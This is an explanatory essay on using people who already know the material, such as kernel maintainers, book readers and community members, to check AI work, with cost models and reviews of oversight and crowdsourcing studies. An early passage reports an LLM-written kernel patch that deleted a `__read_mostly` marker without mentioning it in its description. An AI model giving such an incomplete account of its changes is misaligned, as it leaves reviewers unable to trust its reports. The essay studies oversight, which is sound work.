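# Using people who already know the material to check AI work

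## What makes AI work costly to check and who already knows the material

Checking AI work means deciding whether an AI system's output, such as a code change, a book summary or a mathematical proof, is good enough to rely on. Often any competent person can do this, but sometimes the checker must first know the particular codebase, book, or project and its history. Acquiring that knowledge can take much longer than judging the work. Some people already have it because they use the material, work with it or maintain it. How much AI oversight these people could take on is a practical question for anyone who trains or deploys AI systems.

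A patch to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows why AI work can be hard to check. It went into version 6.15 in 2025 under the name of Sasha Levin, an experienced kernel developer. Drawing on a talk by Levin, Corbet (2025) reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that a large language model (LLM) wrote the whole patch, including its description, and that Levin reviewed and tested it. The patch moved a hash table, a structure for fast lookup, from one programming interface to another. The old code gave the table's size as 128, while the new interface required the exponent 7, because 128 is 2 to the 7th power. The model converted the size correctly and dropped a step that the change had made unnecessary. It also deleted a marker, `__read_mostly`, without mentioning this in the description.

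A good C programmer who had never touched the kernel could look up the marker. It flags data that the kernel reads often and rarely changes, so that such data can sit together in memory and load faster. It is harder to tell whether the deletion did any harm, because that depends on how often this table changes on a running machine and what the kernel uses it for, and neither fact is in the patch. A maintainer is responsible for a software project and decides which changes enter it, and the maintainer who accepted this patch knew both facts. In *ReviewGPT*, a comment under Corbet's article signed nevets (2025), he explained that the table changes only at boot and when someone loads or unloads a module, so the deletion had first looked to him like a bug. But he said the marker could probably go, though in a separate patch, because the table serves only trace output, where speed matters little.

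Still, nevets had missed the deletion when the patch came in. He thought Levin had written the code and would not lightly remove such a marker without mentioning it, so he did not question the change. When the question did come up, knowledge of the code was enough to settle it in a few lines. Maintainers also have less help from labels now, because the kernel project has dropped its requirement to tag AI-assisted patches, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026).

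### Existing context and the two costs

The maintainer drew on existing context, which is knowledge of particular material that an evaluator acquired for other reasons before anyone asked for a check. It overlaps with general expertise, but a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to find faults in model-written code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, took around fifty minutes per item, and could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, they sometimes lacked the knowledge an item required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. The researchers rank this second among their explanations for the contractors' weak results, behind the shortness of their reviews and ahead of the difficulty of some bugs.

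Extra time does not make up for missing context either, unless the person spends it learning that context. On the forum of Modular, the company behind the Mojo programming language, a contributor to the thread *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era* gave the example of two text functions that contradicted the conclusions of a design discussion from December 2023. Someone unaware of that discussion could spend an hour writing the functions by hand or five minutes having an AI write them, and the maintainers would reject them either way.

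Written instructions are a more serious alternative to insiders (people with existing context because they work in, use or maintain the thing concerned). A rubric or a contributor guide can give a stranger context, as far as somebody has written it down. Once the maintainers put the 2023 discussion into a guide, newcomers and AI tools can all use it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. The strategies that developers rated most helpful included organisational support for review, such as documenting implicit knowledge for AI tools. The advantage of insiders therefore shrinks as they record more of their context.

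Checking AI work has two costs. The context cost, C, is the time or money a person needs to learn the material well enough to judge work on it. The checking cost, K, is the time or money they then need to judge one piece of work. If one person judges n pieces of work on the same material, the average cost per judgment is C/n + K.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that used short stories of about 5,000 words, each of which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. If answering a question about a story takes two minutes once the reader knows it, a newcomer spends 17 to 32 minutes on a single question, nearly all of it reading. Over twenty questions on the same story, the average falls to about three minutes per question. Someone who already knows the story well needs only two minutes per question from the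 start.

Existing context is worth most when the material is large and each person has only a few judgments to make about it. A company that needs ten thousand judgments on one codebase can train staff on it, but training makes little sense if the company needs ten judgments on each of a thousand codebases. In that case, people who already know each codebase start to look attractive. But existing context only removes C. Someone still has to spend K on every item, and an insider's hourly rate may be high.

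### Oversight as a matter of price

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim as reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after models reach and surpass broadly human-level performance. One interpretation of the problem is that, beyond some point, people cannot tell good work from bad.

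One can also see the difficulty of checking AI work as a problem of limited human effort. A person who investigated any one of an AI agent's actions for long enough would usually come to understand how good it was, but agents take too many actions for people to do this every time. A project therefore has to decide how much human effort to spend per action, and that determines how subtle a fault its reviewers will catch. On this view, a better oversight method gives more accuracy for the same hours, or the same accuracy for fewer. Delay matters too, because an agent may sit idle while it waits for a verdict. The two views coincide only for actions so subtle that understanding one would take all the human effort the project has. Using reviewers who already know the material reduces the effort needed per action, but it doesn't help with work that nobody could judge however long they spent.

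Researchers study oversight with a design called sandwiching, which dates from 2021. Bowman and colleagues first put it into practice. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-specialists but worse than specialists. The non-specialists try to get reliable results from the model without help from the specialists, who only score the attempt at the end. The non-specialists represent all of us overseeing a more capable future system, and the specialists provide the standard we would lack.

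The 2022 experiment was a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of live specialists. Participants talked to a chat model and then answered multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions that often require specialised knowledge. QuALITY's questions are about the 5,000-word stories, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading a story in full.

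| Percentage of correct answers | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories, five-minute limit (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Specialists, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model together did better than either alone but did not close the gap. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to catch them.

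The gap in the exam column came from a lack of expertise, which takes years to build, while the gap in the stories column came from a lack of context, which half an hour of reading would have supplied. The story questions suit any fluent, college-educated adult who has read the text thoroughly. One participant scored 89% on the stories unaided, against 49% for the other four. Bowman and colleagues suspected that this person read unusually fast and left them out of the results, since the experiment needed people who couldn't already do the task. That was reasonable for their purpose, but actual oversight would benefit from someone who already knows the story, and reading a real codebase or archive takes much longer than half an hour.

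### Users, domain insiders and maintainers

Users know what a thing is for and which of its faults cause them trouble. A person who runs a database every day can often tell that a proposed fix addresses a problem nobody has. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, finds this knowledge missing from many AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a software project, submitted for review), which come with long descriptions of the code and little about the problem. Lamb, who helps maintain the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, has decided to focus his reviewing on people who use the software. Users gain directly when the work serves them and suffer when it visibly fails, but they have much less reason to notice a fault that affects someone else or appears a year later.

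Domain insiders are people in a field who know a particular body of work well, such as a historian who has spent years in one archive or a mathematician who knows every earlier attempt on a conjecture. But *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that even domain experts often have difficulty verifying AI-generated solutions. Insiders also have careers in the field, so a verdict may confirm their own published results, embarrass them, or help a rival.

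Maintainers know why the project is the way it is, including what earlier contributors tried and abandoned. They also have to live with whatever they accept. A good change saves them work and a bad one can leave them with years of repairs, while turning down a good one does them little harm that anyone will notice. Reviewing also used to be a way to learn. Lamb enjoyed it because it taught him new techniques, but he now learns little when his comments get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes.

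There are other ways to get AI work checked. One is to pay people to learn the material, but accurate labels for errors in long pieces of reasoning are slow and expensive to produce, as Recchia and colleagues note. Another is to have AI write critiques or summaries for the human judge. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, model critics caught more bugs than paid contractors did but also invented some, and contractors working with a critic invented fewer than the critic alone. Such tools are now commercial products. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes a set of agents from the AI company Anthropic that review pull requests. Yet Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume, although the most overloaded developers may be the first to turn to the tools. Automatic tests cost little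 to run but cover only what their writers thought to test. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that passing tests and clean-looking code make approval too easy. Formal proof gives the strongest assurance, because a computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. People must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, so AI-written proofs still need mathematicians.

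These methods also change the work left for people. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of the developers who answered the question agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. As tools catch the small faults, more of the remaining questions require knowledge of the project.

### The queue in late 2026

Far more AI work is waiting than the people who know the material can check. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and that the number was still climbing on 1 December. He says code now takes almost no effort to write, while "reviewer capacity from people who understand the system remains scarce." In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck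 in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Some insiders have stopped reviewing. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer for the Linux kernel's memory management, stepped down because of the volume of AI-generated patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. The computer scientist Donald Knuth reviewed and answered reports of errors in his books for fifty years but stopped on 25 November 2026, which Matias (2026) attributes to the large number of LLM-written submissions. However, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, suggested in November that the worst of the surge in patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

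These people already had the context they needed, but the work of checking so many submissions was still enough to overwhelm them. The case for relying on insiders therefore depends on evidence about four questions. How much time or money does existing context save, given the hours that checking still takes? Does it make verdicts more accurate, or only quicker? Whose judgment does it bring in, given that the people who know a thing well are rarely a representative sample of those it affects? What goes wrong when the people judging have a stake in the answer?

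## How much time existing context saves

Judging n pieces of work on the same material costs C + nK in total, where C is the context cost and K the checking cost. Relying on someone who already knows the material replaces C with s, the cost of finding that person, so the share saved is

(C − s) / (C + nK).

The share of time saved shrinks as n grows. If finding a suitable person takes as long as teaching one (s = C), searching saves no time.

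### Hiring people who had already read the book

Novels make a good test of this model because reading time is easy to estimate. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied how accurately AI models summarise whole books. Paying people to read long books just for the study was not feasible, and famous books were unsuitable because the models had probably seen summaries of them in training. The researchers therefore used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to recruit 14 people who said they had read at least one English book published in 2023 or 2024. They then bought 26 of the books these people listed. Nearly all were novels from those two years, but one was nonfiction and two had come out earlier.

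Five models summarised each book, which gave 130 summaries, and GPT-4 split these into 3,158 short claims, such as the claim that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business. The reader labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and backed the label with reasons and quotations where possible. Readers had the book's text on screen and could search it by keyword. They also commented on each summary as a whole. Checking the five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and paid the reader $200, so the whole dataset cost $5,200.

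Nobody timed a newcomer on the same task, so this saving is an estimate. The books averaged 121,467 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 91,000 words, which would take 6 hours to read at an assumed 250 words a minute. A newcomer would therefore have needed about 17 hours per book instead of 11, so existing context saved roughly 35% of the hours. At the readers' pay of about $18 an hour, that is $110 per book and $2,800 for the dataset.

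Existing context saves the same six hours however many summaries each book has, so the percentage saved falls as the number of summaries rises. With one summary per book, checking would have taken 2.2 hours and the saving would have been 73%. With twenty, the saving would have been 12%.

These figures set s to zero, which is probably close to right here. Kim and colleagues looked for readers first and let them name the books, and 14 people supplied 26 titles. This works only if the overseer doesn't mind which books come up, and it limits the material to what people read for pleasure. Finding a reader for one particular book is harder. They obtained a second reader for only two of the 26 books, and they cite the difficulty and cost of finding several people who have read the same one. Someone who has to check work on a particular codebase or archive has the same difficulty finding people who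 already know it.

The estimate also assumes that a newcomer who had just read the book would check no faster than the hired readers, who might have read it months earlier. If the newcomer's fresher memory cut the checking from 11 hours to 10, the saving would fall to 31%. Individual differences mattered at least as much. The standard deviation of the readers' times was 6.34 hours, more than the estimated reading time, so a slow reader who knew the book could easily take longer than a fast one who had to read it first.

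Readers who knew the whole book could also identify what a summary had left out, which checking individual claims can't reveal. They complained about omissions in more than half of each model's summaries.

### Knowing the answer and proving it

Eleven hours for about 121 claims is more than five minutes per claim, which seems long for people who often knew the answer at once. Most of the difficulty they reported was in finding proof. One reader, judging the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", was "able to tell right away whether the claim was true or false" but struggled to find a quotation that showed it. Another said that an accurate citation for claims about style and intent would be the whole book. The readers found nothing to cite for 107 claims. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which describes a similar effort to label summaries sentence by sentence, also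 reports that finding the evidence took the most time.

If the readers had only given verdicts, at an assumed minute each, checking a book's five summaries would have taken two hours, and existing context would have saved 75% of the total time instead of 35%. Requiring proof adds checking time whether or not readers already know the book, so knowing it saves a smaller share of the total.

The quotations that readers gave as proof were often not much use to outsiders anyway. When Kim and colleagues examined the claims that readers had rejected, they found that the quotations covered every part of the reader's reasoning only 51.6% of the time. Even a matching quotation often gave too little context for someone who had not read the book. For instance, a claim would name a character, but the quoted passage had only "she". GPT-4 Turbo also judged the claims less accurately when the researchers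 gave it the readers' quotations instead of the entire book. With the quotations, its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.68 on faithful claims and 0.26 on unfaithful ones. With the entire book, it was 0.93 and 0.39.

When other people must be able to audit a verdict, an organisation can pay insiders to document everything and still receive evidence that only another insider can assess. It can instead ask for evidence only when an insider rejects a claim. That would have saved a lot of work here, because readers marked only 247 of the 3,158 claims as plainly unfaithful. But then nobody sees the reasoning behind mistaken approvals, which are the errors an overseer most needs to find.

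Repeating a sample of the checks with another insider seems more promising to me than either, in cases where another insider exists.

The two second readers covered 115 claims and gave the same label as the original reader 91.3% of the time. Because most claims were faithful, they would have agreed about 77% of the time by chance, judging by the reported kappa of 0.62 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). This agreement is decent, but too low to treat one reader's label as certain. Other researchers still rely on these labels without having read the books. *VeriTrail* (2025), for example, reuses the labels for 22 of the books to test automatic error detection.

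### Writing test claims and judging one's own stories

People who already know the material can also write the test instead of marking the answers. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked 23 people to write pairs of claims about books they had read. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character, so anyone who could verify one could reject the other. The dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, 63 of them recent, and cost $3,330 including quality checks.

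The writers produced 6 to 10 pairs of claims an hour. At about 15 pairs per book, they spent 1.5 to 2.5 hours on a book that would take 6.6 hours to read, so existing context saved 62% to 77% of the time. They worked faster than the readers of AI summaries partly because they could choose what to write about. A person judging a summary must deal with whatever the model wrote, including events the person barely remembers. Researchers can also reuse the same pairs to test every new model, whereas a verdict on a summary applies only to that summary.

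Other people who had read the same books labelled 152 of the claims and matched the intended answer on 148 (97.4%). This is higher than the 91.3% agreement on claims from AI summaries, but the NoCha writers tried to make their claims clearly true or false, while many claims in AI summaries are vague or half right.

In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine experienced writers judged AI summaries of 25 short stories they had written and never put online. For each story, the writer rated three summaries on coverage, accuracy, coherence and analysis, then ranked them. Because the writers already knew their stories, this took them about 5 to 10 minutes per story. The researchers had to read each story first and needed 60 to 90 minutes.

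| Task | Time to learn the material | Time to do the task once it is known | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check five AI summaries of a novel | 6 hours | 11 hours | 35% |
| Check one AI summary of a novel | 6 hours | 2.2 hours | 73% |
| Write 15 pairs of test claims about a novel | 6.6 hours | 1.5–2.5 hours | 73–81% |
| Rate three AI summaries of a short story | 50–85 minutes | 5–10 minutes | 83–94% |

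The table leaves out the effort of finding people who already know the material. Its figures for novels depend on the assumed reading speed, and its figures for short stories come from the researchers' rough timings. The stories averaged about 3,200 words, which takes 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so reading accounts for only a small part of the extra time. The rest presumably went on rereading and working out what the story meant. If learning a novel well enough to judge summaries of it also takes longer than reading it once, the six-hour estimate is too low. If it took twelve hours, existing context would have saved 52% of the time on five summaries.

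The saving in money was smaller, and there may have been none. The writers received $50 per story, which also paid for the use of unpublished work. A stranger's time would have cost $18 to $45 for 60 to 90 minutes, at the $18 to $30 an hour that the NoCha writers earned.

The writers' speed also made their ratings less accurate. Three summaries came to nearly 1,400 words, so a writer who finished in five minutes had time for little beyond reading them. Seven of the nine writers later marked individual errors, which took considerably longer. Summaries that had received the top mark for accuracy, defined on the form as everything being correct, contained 0.89 such errors on average. Overall ratings seem prone to this problem. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares people's labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence judgments from five AI models. The labels matched the average of those judgments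 more closely than they matched the strict rule that one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful.

### Readers who agree and still miss errors

Sentence-by-sentence checking does not solve the problem either. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used stories averaging under 800 words so that everyone could read them in full. Three Upwork workers judged every sentence of 96 AI summaries. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.85) and found 63.5% of the summaries faithful. Researchers often treat labels like these as correct.

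The researchers then checked the summaries in two other ways. Three of them judged each summary and talked through their disagreements, which took about ten hours. Separately, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three new workers decided whether the suggestions were right. After the researchers merged the results and removed false alarms, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful. The original workers had caught 35 of the 60 faulty summaries. The researchers had caught 43 on their own, and had initially agreed with one another on only 46% of the labels. The new workers, using GPT-4's suggestions, caught 50 but also rejected 15 of the 36 faithful summaries.

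In one story, a man turns a woman down because he has a husband, and the husband then insults her. The summary said the man who turned her down also insulted her. Only the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions noticed the error. Most of the missed errors were like this one, involving small details or slight changes of meaning that are obvious once somebody points them out.

These workers had the whole text fresh in mind, as most insiders don't, so knowing the material isn't enough to catch such errors. Their high agreement also suggests correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several evaluators tend to make together. A fourth worker doing the same job would probably have added little, whereas a different way of checking added a lot. In the cost model, each extra round of checks by people who already know the material adds nK to the total.

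### Automatic checks of book-length claims in 2026

A reliable automatic check would change the comparison, because nobody would have to be paid to spend six hours reading a novel. In 2024 no such check existed. The best model on NoCha, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The best automatic checker that Kim and colleagues tried, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its input, scored an F1 of only 0.58 on unfaithful claims. It also saved little money, at about $1.48 per claim compared with $1.65 for the human readers.

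Those scores are out of date. By mid-2025, The Decoder reported, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correctly answering over 90% of questions about stories of up to 192,000 tokens, longer than most novels, though the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 dropped sharply at that length. The test is small, with 36 questions about 30 stories according to Epoch AI. *Narrative World Model* (2026) tested newer models on questions about long fiction. When the models received the chapter that held the answer, Claude Opus 4.8 got every question right and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one of 176. When they relied on the best automatic search to find the evidence, they scored 89.8% and 84.1%. Like the human readers, they had more trouble finding the evidence than judging it. Opus 4.8 had also helped to settle the benchmark's answers, but Gemini's near-perfect score suggests that this made little difference.

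Better search will not settle every claim, however. Karpinska and colleagues had readers examine 121 of the NoCha pairs, and 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book, so there was no single passage to find. *ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports modest scores on NoCha claims, with 64.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.4% for GPT-5 nano. But these are small, cheap models, and the scores count single claims, where guessing gets 50%, so they cannot be compared with the 2024 figures for pairs. They are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which may well check most claims about a novel as accurately as a person who has read it.

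Testing an AI checker would still require people who know the books. Models can write test claims themselves, but *CLIPPER* (2025) suggests that claims generated from outlines are easier than those in NoCha, because human readers ask about details that outlines leave out. A developer who tested a checker only on generated claims could overestimate its accuracy. Claims written by readers are a cheap safeguard at $3 to $5 a pair, and a few hundred of them can test a checker that then handles any number of summaries.

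Novels are an unusually easy case for automation because nearly everything a judge needs is in the text. By contrast, a model that has read every file in a codebase may still not know why the maintainers rejected the same change two years ago.

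## Finding and testing people who know the material

Kim and colleagues found readers cheaply by letting them name the books they had read, but an overseer usually starts with the work and has to find people who know it. The overseer then has to look where that knowledge is common, test what each person knows, and give more weight to answers from those who know more. Several crowdsourcing projects, which divide a job among many people, have tried parts of this and measured the results.

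### Paying students in snacks

For a study published in 2012, Kurtis Heimerl and colleagues put a vending machine called Umati outside the main lecture hall of a university's computer science building. People graded exam answers on its touchscreen and earned credit towards snacks. According to *CommunitySourcing*, Shiwani's class summary of the study, the material consisted of 105 sample answers to 13 questions from a second-semester course.

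In one week, 328 people, 302 of them students, completed 7,771 tasks, according to a talk abstract that Elaine (2012) posted to a course mailing list. Besides grading exam answers, the only task was a survey, so each answer received about 70 grades. Umati was 2% more accurate than a single expert at the same price, or 33% cheaper at the same accuracy. The gain is modest. It depended on hundreds of people who knew the subject walking past with a few minutes to spare, so a snack machine wouldn't help find the few people who understand a particular codebase.

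The researchers also gave the same exams to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to grade, but without success. One version of the job began with five multiple-choice questions on Java and computational complexity, and nobody passed. The researchers also mixed questions with known answers into the grading and excluded anyone who got more than one wrong. According to Shiwani, only 35% of the Mechanical Turk workers failed that check, even though their grades differed greatly from the experts'. The check was meant to catch spam, and a careful person who knows no Java can apparently pass it.

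It also excluded 19% of Umati's users. Some had forgotten to log out, and others were only trying out the machine, so some of those excluded were probably good graders. Known-answer questions can also deter carelessness, but they measure knowledge only if a careful outsider would get them wrong.

### Advertising for people who know the answers

Online advertising can reach people in many different places. For *Quizz*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) bought Google advertisements that invited people to test themselves on topics such as disease symptoms or film directors. Each quiz included questions with known answers, to measure the person's competence, and questions whose answers the researchers didn't yet have and wanted to collect. The participants were unpaid.

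The system reported to Google how much useful information each visitor had supplied, and Google's software then showed the advertisement to people more likely to contribute. The researchers had doubted that they could find willing people with medical knowledge. The software found them on health websites such as Mayo Clinic and HealthLine, whose readers knew a lot about the subject, though most were not professionals.

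To test the targeting, the researchers ran two campaigns for the same quiz with equal budgets and identical advertisements. The targeted campaign used keywords on the quiz's topic and sent feedback to Google, while the untargeted one used keywords from all the quizzes and sent no feedback. The two campaigns attracted about the same number of visitors, but the targeted one produced 2,866 answers and the untargeted one 279.

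Across eight quizzes, the advertising cost about 11 cents per participant. Establishing a fact with an estimated accuracy of 99% cost 16 cents on average, ranging from 2 cents for disease symptoms to 54 cents for matching artists with songs. The song quiz covered so many genres that few people knew all of it. An overseer could have the same trouble with AI work that draws on several fields, because the people in each field know only their own part.

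The researchers also hired people through Mechanical Turk at 5 cents a question and through the freelance site oDesk at $5 to $15 an hour, with bonuses for good scores. Most of them scored barely above chance, and the best was right 68% of the time. Unpaid participants who did badly tended to leave early, while paid workers who did badly kept going because they were paid for every answer or hour. Unpaid participants typically answered within 10 seconds, which suggests that they already knew the answers, while paid workers took about a minute.

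In this comparison, the unpaid participants had clicked on an advertisement about the topic, whereas the paid workers came from general marketplaces, so the result doesn't show that pay lowers quality. Paying people found through the targeted advertisements would have separated the effect of pay from the effect of recruitment. The result does show that a flat rate gives people who know little a reason to stay, so anyone who pays for checking has to test for knowledge.

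### How much information an answer carries

To decide whose answers were worth most, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich used a measure from information theory. Suppose a question has n options, a person picks the right one with probability q, and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The information in one answer, in bits, is

I(q, n) = log₂ n + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(n − 1)).

The first term is the uncertainty before the person answers. The other two are negative and subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A question with four equally likely options starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. An answer from someone who is right 90% of the time leaves 0.63 bits, so it supplies 1.37 bits. Someone who is right 60% of the time supplies only 0.40 bits, and a guesser, who is right 25% of the time, supplies nothing. A person who is always wrong supplies 0.42 bits, because their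 answer rules out one option.

The differences are much larger when there are only two options, such as accepting or rejecting a change. Someone who is right 90% of the time then supplies 0.53 bits per verdict, about 18 times the 0.03 bits from someone who is right 60% of the time. Adding mediocre checkers is therefore a poor substitute for finding a good one when verdicts are yes or no.

The measure can also be used to compare recruitment methods, but the totals in the Quizz paper are hard to interpret. They come to 2.6 bits per answer for the targeted campaign. A four-option question can yield at most 2 bits, so the totals would make sense as bits only if the questions had at least seven options.

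In practice q is unknown, so Quizz estimated it from the known-answer questions. It started by treating every value of q as equally likely and updated after each answer. It valued a person's answers at the expected information minus one standard deviation, so that a newcomer with a lucky start counted for less than someone with a long record. At each step it chose between testing the person further and asking an open question, based partly on the chance that they would leave.

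Luck is a serious problem in short tests. A guesser gets at least eight out of ten yes-or-no questions right about 5% of the time, so about five in a hundred applicants who know nothing would look like experts. With four options per question, the chance falls to 0.04%. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) similarly notes that getting a third of the answers wrong is much weaker evidence for dismissing someone after a few tasks than after thirty. The selection method in *Cheaper and Better* (2015) therefore penalises workers whose accuracy is still uncertain.

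*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) takes from earlier research a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. Someone who makes a hundred judgments would answer ten of these questions, which adds a tenth to their work, while someone who makes four would answer two, which adds half. Testing therefore adds proportionally more work for people who make only a few judgments, and these are the people whose existing context saves the most work per judgment.

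The overseer can use estimates of q to weight the verdicts. If people make their errors independently, the best weight for a yes-or-no verdict is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). Under that rule, it takes six agreeing people who are each right 60% of the time to outvote one person who is right 90% of the time. But insiders often learned the material from the same sources or from one another, so their errors may be correlated. If they are, the rule gives too much weight to their agreement.

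### Community members compared with general workers

Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020), in *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, tested whether belonging to a community makes people better at checking its data. Local Alcoholics Anonymous groups publish their own meeting times, so software that builds a single list has to extract them from many differently organised websites. To check the software's results, participants judged whether a web page listed meetings, checked and corrected the details of individual meetings, and looked for meetings the software had missed.

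The first group were general Mechanical Turk workers from an earlier study. The second were Mechanical Turk workers who said they belonged to a twelve-step fellowship such as AA and passed a short screening survey. The third were unpaid volunteers from InTheRooms, an online community for people in recovery, where the researchers paid $6,000 to advertise.

| | General workers | Screened workers | Community volunteers |
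|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a page lists meetings | 56.4% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Correct on the details of a meeting | 71.5% | 73.5% | 76.9% |
| Correct on missed meetings | 79.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Average time to judge ten pages | 238 seconds | 315 seconds | 343 seconds |
| Time to recruit the group | About a week | Two weeks | Two months |
| Cost per person, including recruitment | $3.13 | $3.18 | $13.33 |

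The volunteers' advantage was largest on the question that depended most on knowing AA. AA websites list picnics, office hours and service meetings with times and addresses, just as they do recovery meetings. The researchers looked through the pages and found some event listings that only community members had classified correctly. The groups did not differ significantly in finding missed meetings, which required little beyond careful reading.

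Although they already knew the material, the volunteers took 44% longer than general workers to judge the pages, so some of their accuracy may have come from effort. But effort can't explain all of it, because the screened workers took nearly as long and were 12 percentage points less accurate. Some of the screened workers may not have been fellowship members. The screening survey asked which fellowship they belonged to, how many meetings they attended each week, and which word was missing from a sentence in AA's twelfth tradition. Anyone could make up answers to the first two questions and look up the third. Of the 660 people who took the survey, 480 passed.

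Pay may have mattered too, since Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing quickly. But the volunteers differed from the screened workers in pay, screening and where they came from, so the study cannot separate these effects. Rubya and colleagues suggest repeating it with paid InTheRooms members and unpaid general workers.

The volunteers also chose "not sure" more often, for 9.5% of pages compared with 2.1% for general workers. The page accuracy figures exclude those answers, so part of the volunteers' lead came from declining to guess. An overseer should value this, because they can send a page marked "not sure" to someone else, whereas a wrong answer goes straight into the list.

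Whether the volunteers were worth four times the price depends on the task. According to the Quizz formula, a volunteer's verdict on a page carries about 0.146 bits of information, a screened worker's 0.032 and a general worker's 0.012. The volunteers and the screened workers supplied about the same amount of information per dollar, nearly three times as much as the general workers. This calculation is rough because it treats everyone in a group as equally accurate. For finding missed meetings, the volunteers' gain of two percentage points can't justify the higher price.

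Community members can contribute more than accurate answers to a fixed question. For *Crowdsourcing in the Field*, Agapie, Teevan and Monroy-Hernández (2015) organised crowdsourced reports on 11 events, mostly local ones, with 84 paid workers and volunteers. Paid outsiders mostly recorded what they saw. After one of them covered a neighbourhood crime-prevention meeting, a local blogger complained that the report lacked context and wanted a reporter with a stake in the community.

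Volunteers supplied more of that context, along with their opinions. One wrote "I love supporting local business!" about a group shopping trip, and some co-authors who covered a conference reported mainly on their own papers. Some paid workers assigned to photograph a cold spell submitted pictures from the internet. The evidence is weaker than in the AA study, because paid workers and volunteers mostly covered different events and Agapie and colleagues did not measure the reports' accuracy. Still, it suggests that outsiders could verify whatever can be checked from the material alone, and insiders could explain what it means.

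### Testing people when nobody has the answers

Quizz could test people cheaply because somebody already knew which symptoms go with which disease. For a large codebase or an unpublished archive, only an insider can write a good test question, so the overseer needs one insider to find the others. The overseer also can't learn much about what a person knows of one codebase by asking about another. If the overseer reuses a small set of questions, people start to recognise them, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes.

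Testing whether someone knows the material is easier than testing whether they can judge work on it. Pairs of true and false claims about a novel, like those Karpinska and colleagues used, would quickly identify someone who hadn't read it. But the workers who checked short-story summaries for Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues had just read the stories and still missed many errors. A quiz can therefore screen out people who don't know the material, but it can't show that the rest will notice errors.

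Past cases with known outcomes come closer to the real task. For example, an overseer could show other kernel developers the patch that silently deleted `__read_mostly` and see who objects. But the better insiders know the project, the more likely they are to remember the case. Outcomes are also much easier to learn for work that was accepted. If a maintainer turned down a good change, people may never learn that it was good.

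Another substitute is to plant errors in sound work and count how many a reviewer finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers this way, and the same method could test people. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions like these should be a good test of whether a reviewer already knows the material, because the remaining text may look fine to anyone who doesn't know what belongs there.

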